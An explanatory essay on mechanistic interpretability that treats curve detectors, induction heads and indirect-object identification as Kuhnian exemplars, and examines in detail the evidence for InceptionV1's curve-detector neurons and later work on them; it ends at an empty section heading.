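# Curve detectors, induction heads and indirect-object identification as standard examples in interpretability

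## What an exemplar is, and the terms of circuit analysis

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the procedure a trained neural network uses to compute its output. Researchers have to discover this procedure because nobody wrote it. Training produced it by adjusting the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs were good. Newcomers to the field learn what a successful answer looks like largely from the worked cases of curve detectors, induction heads and indirect-object identification.

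Curve detectors are a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classification network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that each neuron responds to curves at one orientation, and that a person can see how it does so by reading the weights. The group, then at OpenAI, defended these claims at length in further articles through 2021.

Induction heads are components of language models that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, they make B more likely. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described them in very small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that they might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions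 that comes from having more earlier text to use.

The indirect-object case concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley claimed in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) that 26 components produce most of this behavior. They also reported that their explanation failed the hardest of their own tests.

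### Learning from solved problems

The idea of an exemplar comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. The book made the word "paradigm" famous but used it loosely, and a sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two uses. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn therefore separated two main senses. One covers everything members of a scientific community share, including laws, models and values. He gave the other a new name, "exemplars", meaning "the concrete problem-solutions that students encounter from the start of their scientific education". He also included the solutions in the research literature from which working scientists learn how to do their job.

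Kuhn rejected the common view that science students first learn a theory and its rules, then do problems for practice. His main illustration is Newton's second law, $f = ma$. For a falling body the law becomes $mg = m\,\frac{d^2s}{dt^2}$. For a simple pendulum it becomes $mg\sin\theta = -ml\,\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}$, and for a gyroscope it takes a form that hardly looks related. The formula alone is not enough for a student to work out the forces in a new situation. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the problems at the end. The difficulty goes away when they see that a new problem is like one they have already met. Kuhn thought this ability to see likenesses was the main thing students acquire, and he doubted that a full list of criteria could replace it.

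According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles, suggests how to approach them, and sets the standard for judging proposed solutions. That standard can change what counts as a fault. Many people in the seventeenth century thought poorly of Newton's theory of gravitation because it gave no mechanism for a force acting at a distance. Once physicists had accepted it as a model of good work, nobody held the same gap against Coulomb's law of electrical attraction, and the similarity of Coulomb's equation to Newton's even counted in its favour. Presumably later work can copy an exemplar's weaknesses as easily as its strengths.

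In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that Kuhn's account of fields without a settled paradigm reminded them of interpretability, which had no consensus on what to study, what methods to use, or how to evaluate results. The three cases gave researchers something to agree on, and they are now used in courses and benchmarks. Treating them as exemplars raises four questions. What did researchers learn from each case about method and evidence? Did the claims about it hold up under later tests? Are circuits like these typical of what happens in neural networks? And has newer work, such as the attribution graphs that Anthropic's researchers draw for their Claude models, replaced them?

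### Features, circuits and the three claims

An image classifier like InceptionV1 takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category it knows. In between lie layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

The $x$'s are outputs of neurons in the previous layer, and $b$ is a constant. Activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. A neuron in this kind of network applies the same weights to a small window at every position in the image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of numbers (5 by 5, for instance) that a researcher can view as a picture. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 distinct neurons, which is few enough for a group to go through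 one by one, according to Distill, the online journal that published the curve articles.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Sometimes a single neuron represents it, as with the curves. More generally a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that is responsible for a particular behaviour. In the 2020 work the nodes of this graph are features and the edges are the weights between them. *Zoom In* put forward three claims about these objects:

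1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, they correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand in the same way.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative but deliberately stated them strongly. They were following the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839, two of which lasted and one of which was badly wrong.

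The support for the claims was uneven from the start. The first was based on thousands of hours spent looking at individual neurons, although other researchers doubted that neurons which seem to track a concept really do. The second was based on a handful of worked circuits. It can also be tested, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights are edited. For universality, the third claim, the group had only what it called anecdotal evidence. It had seen a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several image networks. Universality still matters a good deal, because if every network had its own features and circuits, researchers would have to pick a few important models to study and hope that developers stopped replacing them every year.

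### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons do not represent a single thing, which is a problem for the first claim. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether it was responding to something cats and cars have in common, and concluded that it was not. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. They make circuits hard to read because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

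The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many neurons that also carry other features. In the 2020 example, one layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars fairly cleanly, from car windows at the top of its input region and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Superposition is geometrically possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, though only $n$ that are exactly so.

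Olah and colleagues hoped that somebody would find a way to "unfold" polysemantic neurons into pure features. The tool that researchers later adopted for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Write $x$ for the list of activations at some point in the model. The autoencoder computes feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and from these a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

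$$f = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the basic version, training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activating many features at once. Each feature has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and there can be many times more features than neurons. Training doesn't guarantee that a feature will mean something to a person, so researchers still have to look at what activates it. The features also don't explain whatever the reconstruction leaves out.

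### Inside a transformer

Induction heads and the indirect-object circuit are found in transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Most transformers alternate between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads working in parallel. MLP layers consist of ordinary neurons and process each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each.

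After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns these into probabilities for the next token. The difference between two logits is a convenient measure of how much more likely the model makes one token than the other. If the logit for "Mary" exceeds that for "John" by 3, the model gives "Mary" about twenty times the probability of "John".

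Layers only add to the residual stream, so its value at any point is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel through which any layer can pass information to any later one. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP layers so far have a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected the stream to be unusually hard to interpret.

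Attention heads turned out to be easier. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work splits into two parts, one deciding where it reads from and the other what it writes. For a head at position $i$, reading from positions $j$ up to and including its own, the output is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive, sum to one, and come from scoring each pair of positions with a matrix $W_{QK}$ (the letters stand for "query" and "key"). This scoring is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The matrix $W_{OV}$ ("output" and "value") makes up the OV circuit, which determines what the head adds to the stream from the positions it attends to. For example, a head that copies names needs a QK circuit that gives high weight to an earlier name and an OV circuit that raises that name's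 logit.

MLP layers were much harder to analyse. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the small models they studied and called this a major weakness of the work. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which has MLP layers, but did not intervene on them, so the indirect-object circuit describes only attention heads.

It also uses the word "circuit" more coarsely than *Zoom In* did, as Wang and colleagues point out. Their nodes are whole attention heads, each at a given token position, while the nodes in *Zoom In* were features. A head can do several jobs, so identifying it as a node does not establish which feature it carries. The evidence also differs. Researchers can inspect the grid of weights between two curve neurons without showing the network any images, whereas the evidence for a set of heads in GPT-2 small comes mostly from changing what those heads do while the model reads particular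 sentences.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest such change is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative to see what the model can no longer do. Choosing the replacement is difficult. Zero ablation uses zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may rely on the component's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. For example, if every input is a sentence about two people and a gift, ablating a head in either of these ways can remove the information about which name it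 was carrying but keep the information that it was carrying a name.

Mean and resample ablation can still give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a paper on how language models compensate for damage, describes mean ablation as inserting an average activation and resample ablation as averaging the effects of many insertions. Suppose a head outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and a later neuron passes on only positive values. Mean ablation feeds the neuron 0, so it outputs 0. With resample ablation, the neuron outputs 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5.

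Activation patching is the more general technique of inserting an activation from one input into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one MLP layer's output with the saved output from the same layer. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the layer carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. The researcher repeats this for every layer. Because both prompts are English sentences about where something is, this comparison cannot detect a component that only registers that the text is English. Detecting that component would take a different pair of prompts, such as one in English and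 one in Italian.

What a patch tests depends on its direction. Noising, as Heimersheim and Nanda call it, puts activations from a corrupted prompt (one altered so that the original answer no longer fits) into a run on the original prompt, and tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising puts a component's original activation into a run on the corrupted prompt, and tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If a behaviour needs two components, A and B, noising either one breaks it, so noising identifies both, but denoising A alone achieves nothing while B is still corrupted. If either component is enough, noising A has no effect because B still produces the behaviour, and an experimenter who tried nothing else would conclude that A was irrelevant. GPT-2 small contains backup heads that behave rather like this. Patching alone also does not show whether a component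 acts directly or through others, and Wang and colleagues developed a refinement called path patching to test this.

These choices can change a result, and researchers often leave them unstated. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, lists three that change results: the replacement value, the metric, and the set of inputs used for comparison. It also cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that bears on what "locating" means. The layers where patching-style experiments locate a fact in a language model do not predict which layer is best to edit to change that fact.

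## How curve detectors were identified and traced through the weights

When Olah and colleagues began publishing on curves, researchers disagreed about whether the neurons in an image classifier track properties that a person could put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a dog's ear. Some thought it was almost obvious that they do, since many papers had reported neurons for eyes, heads or cars. Others thought that networks respond mostly to texture, or to patterns too faint for people to see, and that earlier researchers had misinterpreted the neurons they reported.

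The dispute was hard to settle because few people had clear words for the difference between an object detector and a detector of a texture that usually accompanies the object. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a conference talk on networks like InceptionV1, Olah (2020) gave the example of a neuron that fires for photographs of dog heads. It might instead be detecting snouts, or a kind of fur that only grows on heads, and the photographs alone cannot rule these out. He added that machine learning had no tradition of evaluating such claims. The answer mattered because if neurons and the connections between them are meaningful, it should be possible to reverse engineer a whole network.

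Curves made a good test case because detecting them is only a modest step beyond detecting edges. Both sides already accepted that the first layer of an image network reliably forms Gabor filters, which detect edges at particular angles. Curves are also easy to draw, so an experimenter can produce as many as needed, and the neurons that detect them are close enough to the input that a person can follow every path back to the pixels. But detecting curves in natural images is arguably still unsolved in classical computer vision, and InceptionV1 learned to do it while being trained only to classify photographs.

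### Four claims about ten neurons

The group concentrated on ten neurons in an early layer called 3b. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each has a preferred orientation and fires less as a curve turns further from it. The group excluded neurons that respond to straight lines or sharp corners, and neurons that use curves to detect something larger, such as a circle or a spiral.

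It is fairly easy to show that when one of these neurons fires strongly, there is a curve in the image. The group wanted to defend four further claims, and kept them apart because a sceptic could accept one and reject another:

- Causality: the neurons detect curves themselves and not something that tends to appear alongside curves.
- Generality: they respond to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii, whatever the colour, brightness or texture.
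- Purity: they have no meaningful second function, so they are not polysemantic.
- Family: together, the ten neurons cover all orientations.

Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence that bear on these claims, four about what makes a neuron fire and three about its weights. None is specific to curves, and the group offered the list as a toolkit for testing other features.

### What makes the neurons fire

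The first kind of evidence is feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to increase the neuron's activation. Everything in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the group treated this as evidence of causality. For the curve neurons, the picture always contains curves, even when the program also optimises for varied images. A neuron that responded about equally to curves and cat faces should have produced both. But the method only shows what excites a neuron most, so it could miss a weaker response to something quite different.

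To see the rest of the range, the group looked at how neuron 3b:379 (number 379 in the layer) responds to images from ImageNet, the photograph collection on which InceptionV1 learned its categories. It fires in about 11% of cases. Before the network sets negative values to zero, its average value is about −200, so most of the time it is nowhere near firing. The group sampled images at random from every part of the range, not just the top:

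| Value of 3b:379 | What the images show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the feature visualisation |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for instance too flat or slightly off-orientation |
| Near zero | Mostly straight lines or no arcs, with some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation |

This makes it less likely that the neuron has a hidden second function, because the neuron responds weakly to poorer examples of the same feature. It also shows that a curve at the wrong angle suppresses the neuron more than the absence of a curve does.

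Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so the photographs alone don't establish whether it detects curves or clocks. The group checked this with attribution, which calculates how much each earlier neuron contributed to the response to a given image. For a neuron in the previous layer, 3a, the contribution is roughly its output multiplied by the weight connecting it to 3b:379. For each photograph, the group visualized the combination of earlier neurons that mattered, and found that the curves in the photographs made 3b:379 fire.

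Nick Cammarata, a member of the group, then labelled more than 800 images by hand, a fixed number from each band of activation, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. He used the labels "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve" (a curve more than 45 degrees off). The labels separated cleanly by activation, but quite a few images he had labelled "unrelated" made the neuron fire. Attribution suggested that many of these contained subtle curves he had missed. After hundreds of images, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. The group concluded that in these cases the neuron was better than a person at detecting curves.

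We should treat that conclusion with some caution, because the attribution pictures are made from whatever earlier neurons contributed. Most of those neurons detect lines and small curves, so the pictures would probably look curved anyway.

### Two pictures of the same neuron

Neuron 3b:379 is very selective when it fires strongly, but it rarely does. Above zero, the frequency of an activation falls exponentially with its size, so strong responses are too rare to see on a plot of probability density, which shows how often each activation occurs. On the same plot, the neuron seems to fire weakly or not at all on most of the images labelled as curves, as if it missed most curves.

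Labelling errors could explain much of this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of a million images the neuron fires strongly on 1,000, all of them curves, and does not fire on 890,000. If the labeller wrongly sees a curve in 1% of those 890,000, that adds 8,900 apparent misses, about nine times the 1,000 curves the neuron detected. The group thought that labelling error and the rarity of clear curves explained at least part of the pattern, so it did not report recall, the share of all curves that the neuron detects.

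It used a second measure as well, the contribution to expected value. If $p(a)$ is the probability density of activation $a$, the neuron's average output is

$$E[a] = \int a\,p(a)\,da$$

A density plot shows $p(a)$, while the second measure shows $a\,p(a)$, which weights each activation by its size. Cases where the neuron doesn't fire therefore contribute nothing. Large activations count for more because later neurons multiply each activation by a weight, so larger ones affect them more. If the positive activations followed an exact exponential distribution, those more than three times the average positive activation would make up only 5% of firings but 20% of the expected value. The group considered this choice conservative because some parts of the network pass on only the highest value in a region, which makes strong activations even more important.

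Measured by expected value, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's output. The density plot is better for showing what the neuron does on a typical image patch, where it is usually inactive, while expected value is better for assessing the information its output carries to the rest of the network. The group attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. That may well be right, but the 55% figure does not by itself establish that the neuron responds only to curves.

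### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Photographs do not come with measurements of their curves' orientation and radius, so the group drew its own curves, as visual neuroscientists do when studying brain cells. Some simple drawings excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. The drawings that excited a neuron most had about the same orientation and curvature as its feature visualisation. Changing the colours or filling in the shape made little difference, which supports the idea that the neurons respond to curves in general.

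The neurons respond to curvature as well as orientation, although they also respond partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. To test whether curvature mattered, the group drew angles made of two straight lines, then rounded off the corner in steps. A neuron responded to an angle when either line ran along the tangent of its preferred curve, and responded most where the whole angle looked most like that curve. The strongest response grew with each step of rounding.

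Barely perceptible changes in the orientation or curvature of the drawings could also shift the activation by several standard deviations. The group called the detectors fragile. It had varied only these two properties, and expected that someone free to alter every pixel could find worse cases.

For the joint tuning test, the group took photographs that excited one curve neuron, rotated them, and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each neuron's response is bell-shaped around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stops firing, the next one starts. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing rather than ten different things that all look curved.

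The ten neurons leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. The group pointed to "double curve" detectors, which respond to two orientations each and help fill the gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers. The group could not explain why curve neurons respond slightly to short lines perpendicular to the curve. This response might help detect wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, or it might be a side effect of how the network builds its line detectors.

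### Reading the weights

The remaining evidence comes from the network's weights. Researchers often look at first-layer weights because these connect directly to pixel colours and make sense as pictures. A weight between two deeper neurons is hard to interpret without knowing what both neurons respond to. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare this problem to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the engineer has to invent names for the stored values. They use each neuron's feature visualisation as its name, which makes the grid of weights between two neurons readable.

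Many neurons in InceptionV1 receive their input through a bottleneck, a step that compresses the previous layer's output into fewer channels. The group multiplied together the weights on either side of the bottleneck and read the result as a single grid. This can mislead because it ignores the step between them that sets negative values to zero. For example, Voss and colleagues describe neurons that detect the boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture excites such a neuron in one arrangement and inhibits it in the other, so the multiplied weights cancel and texture seems not to matter.

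The network builds its curve detectors over five layers. Gabor filters in the first layer combine into more flexible edge detectors in the second, which respond to an edge even if it moves a little or swaps its light and dark sides. The third layer combines these into detectors for lines and very small curves. The fourth layer, 3a, has larger early curve detectors, and the fifth, 3b, combines these with lines to make the ten neurons described above.

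The last step, from early curve detectors in 3a to full curve detectors in 3b, is the clearest. Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors have the same orientation, the 5 by 5 grid of weights between them contains a curve of positive weights, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. The 3b neuron is excited when the 3a neuron detects a small piece of curve at each point along the larger curve. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the orientations match more closely. If the orientations are opposed, the weights along the curve are negative, which fits the earlier finding that curves at the wrong angle give 3b:379 its lowest values.

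The grids of weights also rotate with the detectors. If two curve neurons have preferred orientations 45 degrees apart, their weights are rotated by about the same amount. The group called this equivariance. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe it in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* as a general tendency of networks to learn many transformed copies of one feature, with symmetric weights between them. It makes the circuit much easier to explain, since someone who understands one curve neuron more or less understands all ten. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work in the Alignment Newsletter, estimated the simplification at about fiftyfold.

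Later neurons that use the curve detectors' output provide a separate check, since the features they detect should also involve curves if the detectors really signal curves. Olah and colleagues found that features for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature all draw on the curve detectors in the expected way. The labels become less certain in the next layer, 4a. One neuron there looked like an upward-facing curve detector with a confusing response at two other angles, until photographs showed that it was detecting the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The group took this as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

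Reading a neuron's weights should reveal a second cause of firing even if none of the images shown to the network triggers it. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one in the curve neurons, but they reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Voss and colleagues, who generally looked at the largest weights, said they did not know how much of the explanation the small ones might contain.

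### Rebuilding the neurons by hand

As a final test, the group built curve detectors without training. Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of an empty network according to the group's account of the algorithm, and Cammarata extended the work, which covered hundreds of neurons across five layers, with about 50,000 parameters. According to Shah, they set the weights without looking at the original network. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the two networks on drawn curves and found that the hand-set neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

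Building a network from the explanation is a demanding test because an explanation can sound complete while leaving out a step, and the network would then fail. The success shows that the algorithm the group described is enough to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 does nothing else. Shah notes that, unlike the original, the copy was not robust to colour and texture. So the group had understood how the network handles shape better than how it ignores everything else, which a general curve detector must also do.

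In his talk, Olah also reported editing the original network by removing a neuron that detects right-facing heads with necks, after which the network misclassified animals that faced right.

Newcomers could learn a standard of evidence from this work, which was to test one neuron in many independent ways and then rebuild it. The tests miss different kinds of errors, so a mistaken interpretation would have to pass all of them. Olah and colleagues thought the result met the standards of neuroscience, though they admitted they had not fully ruled out that the neuron also responded to some rare second stimulus. Shah wrote that he was often convinced after three sources of evidence, and the group would then present three more.

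The group expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. It argued that such effort is not usually necessary, because a feature visualisation and a set of example images show the basics of most neurons in seconds. In his 2020 talk, Olah said that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". Few of those can have been studied as closely as 3b:379, and the group said it had spent only a few minutes on many neurons in the early layers.

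## What later work changed about curve detectors

Later papers on InceptionV1 mostly accept that the ten neurons in layer 3b respond to curves. They examine whether the family is complete and whether a single neuron is the right unit to describe. Other researchers have looked for curve features in different networks or tested how much feature visualisation can prove.

### Filling the gaps in the family

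The 2020 researchers claimed that their neurons together cover all orientations, although their plots showed gaps. Liv Gorton returned to these gaps in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. If superposition spreads some features over several neurons, a missing curve detector could exist as a combination of neurons.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. The model computes a list of activations at every position in an image. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favouring those with large activations because most positions show background and produce small ones. The autoencoder for layer 3b had eight times as many features as neurons. To save computing power, Gorton trained it on only one of the layer's parallel branches, the one whose neurons have 5 by 5 windows. Earlier work had found the curve detectors concentrated in that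 branch.

Gorton then tested the network on drawn curves, as the 2020 group had done, and made radial tuning plots. In these plots, the direction from the centre shows the orientation of the drawn curve, and the distance shows the response strength in standard deviations. A detector that responds most to one orientation appears as a petal pointing in that direction. Some of the autoencoder's features closely matched known neurons, and others had petals in several of the sectors that the ten neurons leave empty.

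One of the "double curve" neurons, 3b:359, suggests where the missing detectors were. The autoencoder broke it down mainly into three features, two that each respond to a single orientation and one that still responds to both. Gorton suspected the double feature was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on active features. As the penalty increased, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single features rose. This fits the idea that two separate curve features share the neuron. It also means the result depends partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

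There is less evidence for the new detectors than for 3b:379. Gorton called the work "a very early report" and offered examples instead of a systematic defence. The evidence consists of example images, feature visualisations and responses to drawn curves. Gorton did not trace the features through the weights or rebuild them by hand. Gorton also trained an autoencoder on all the branches of 3b together, and found that even the feature most concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch had about a fifth of its positive weight outside it. Curve features were among the most concentrated, but the original autoencoder could still have missed features that span branches.

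### One circle or many detectors

Even if an autoencoder can find curve detectors that the neurons don't show, there may be no good answer to how many there are in total. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders only on points on a circle. The autoencoders reduced their loss by covering the circle with more and narrower features, and the loss kept falling up to dozens of features. A circle has no natural number of pieces, so the number of features depended on the autoencoder. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that autoencoders often divide one part of a concept more finely than necessary and cover another part several times over.

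Turning a curve through 360 degrees brings it back to where it started, so its possible orientations form a circle. One number, the angle $\theta$, specifies the curve's orientation, but the circle takes up two dimensions, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Researchers call smooth shapes like this manifolds and have found them in many networks, including a Claude model.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the curve detectors are pieces of one such manifold. Most of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and they include Nick Cammarata, who labelled the 800 images for the original study. Their tool, a block-sparse featurizer, resembles a sparse autoencoder but groups its directions into blocks:

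$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

Here $D_g$ is a block of several directions, $z_g$ lists one coordinate for each direction in the block, and $S$ is the small set of blocks in use. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is penalized for each active direction separately, so it does best by assigning a different direction to each slice of the circle. The block version limits only how many blocks are active. It keeps the blocks with the greatest length $\lVert z_g \rVert$, and their coordinates can take any value, including negative ones. The length measures how strongly the concept is present, and the coordinates give the position within the shape.

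Fel and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, made by adding together points from known shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Individual blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for a standard autoencoder. Because the researchers built this data to fit the method's assumptions, the result shows that autoencoders can break up a manifold when there is one, but not whether InceptionV1 contains any.

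Fel and colleagues found a single block in InceptionV1 that stays active for drawn curves of every orientation and reconstructs the whole family as one connected shape. They conclude that the neurons and the autoencoder features both show this shape only in fragments, and that the large number of autoencoder features is an artefact of the autoencoder.

This conclusion is more convincing for the autoencoder features than for the neurons, because the features exist only as a result of training an autoencoder, while the neurons are parts of InceptionV1. Each neuron sets its own negative values to zero and has its own weights to the next layer, and the 2020 group's explanation of how the network builds curve detectors depends on those weights. The same activity can be described as ten overlapping bell-shaped responses or as a point moving around a loop. The loop is a simpler description of what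 the layer represents, and it makes the question of "missing" detectors less interesting because the layer already represents a continuous range of orientations. The neurons are still needed to explain how the network computes the loop.

### Harmonics and echoes

Fel and colleagues gave the curve block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, to see what it would do with them. They recorded the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ for drawn curves at every orientation and split it into Fourier harmonics, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn:

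$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{k \ge 1} \left(a_k \cos k\theta + b_k \sin k\theta\right)$$

The part with $k=1$, which accounts for 59% of the variance, repeats only after a full turn, so it distinguishes all orientations. The part with $k=2$ (18%) repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for a curve and its opposite. The part with $k=3$ (12%) repeats every 120 degrees.

The higher harmonics come from InceptionV1. Fourier analysis can find some power at every harmonic even in noise, so Fel and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced everything in the block's input beyond the first harmonic with random noise of equal strength. Each higher harmonic then made up about 0.04% of the variance in the block's output, hundreds of times less than with the real data. In the network's raw response, before the block processed it, the second and third harmonics made up even more of the variance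 (26% and 17%) than they did in the block's output on the real data.

However, random noise is an easy baseline to beat. A bell-shaped response narrower than a cosine wave must contain higher harmonics. For example, in an evenly spaced family of detectors whose bell curves have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the first three harmonics would account for about 54%, 31% and 12% of the variance. The 2020 group had already measured bell-shaped responses in the curve neurons, so the harmonics may be another way to describe that tuning, and a comparison with noise cannot rule this out.

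In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) reported that curve neurons in the two layers before 3b also respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from the ones they prefer. They called these secondary responses echoes and found none in 3b. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun's plainer account of the 2026 work, says that families of early neurons whose responses repeat every 180 degrees read off the second harmonic, which helps explain the echoes.

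Echoes can arise in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's value before the network removes negatives is

$$0.5 + \cos\theta + 0.8\cos 2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from its preferred orientation. This gives 2.3 at the preferred orientation, −0.3 at 90 degrees and 0.3 at 180 degrees. Once the network sets negative values to zero, the neuron has a strong response in one direction and a weak echo in the opposite one.

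The first and third harmonics are both negative at 180 degrees, so they can cancel the echo that a second harmonic would otherwise produce. This is how 3b can have clean neurons despite a large second harmonic. The harmonics don't explain why the earlier layers have echoes. A likely reason is that the network builds its early curve detectors out of lines, and a straight line looks the same after half a turn. The negative weights between opposed detectors in 3a and 3b would then help to remove the echo.

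### Curve features in other networks

The original group did not publish everything it had found about universality. According to *Curve Detectors*, every vision model the group had explored in detail contained neurons that detect curves. Their odd, weak response to short perpendicular lines also appeared both in models trained on ImageNet and in models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places.

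The group planned three articles on the curve family, covering its behaviour, its circuits and a comparison between models. The second, *Curve Circuits*, came out in January 2021. The third seems never to have appeared, as none of the nine articles in Distill's index of the series compares curve detectors across models. Readers therefore have the group's claim that curve detectors are common, but no count of the models it checked and no measure of how closely the neurons matched.

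More recent evidence comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a token. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer of three such models, with about 6,600 features labelled by hand. The researchers found curve features in the second layer of a transformer trained to classify images. When they repeated the radial tuning test, each feature responded at a specific angle, and together the features spanned all angles.

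Finding curve detectors in a transformer supports universality better than finding them in another network like InceptionV1 would have, because a transformer processes images so differently. But these detectors are autoencoder features, and an autoencoder trained on a continuous circle would also produce a neat set of detectors at different angles. It is therefore safer to conclude that both networks represent the orientation of curves than that both divide it into a similar family of units. The transformer's detectors may also be less general. A corner detector in its first layer fails when the corner is split between patches, whereas a neuron in InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every position.

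### What feature visualisation can prove

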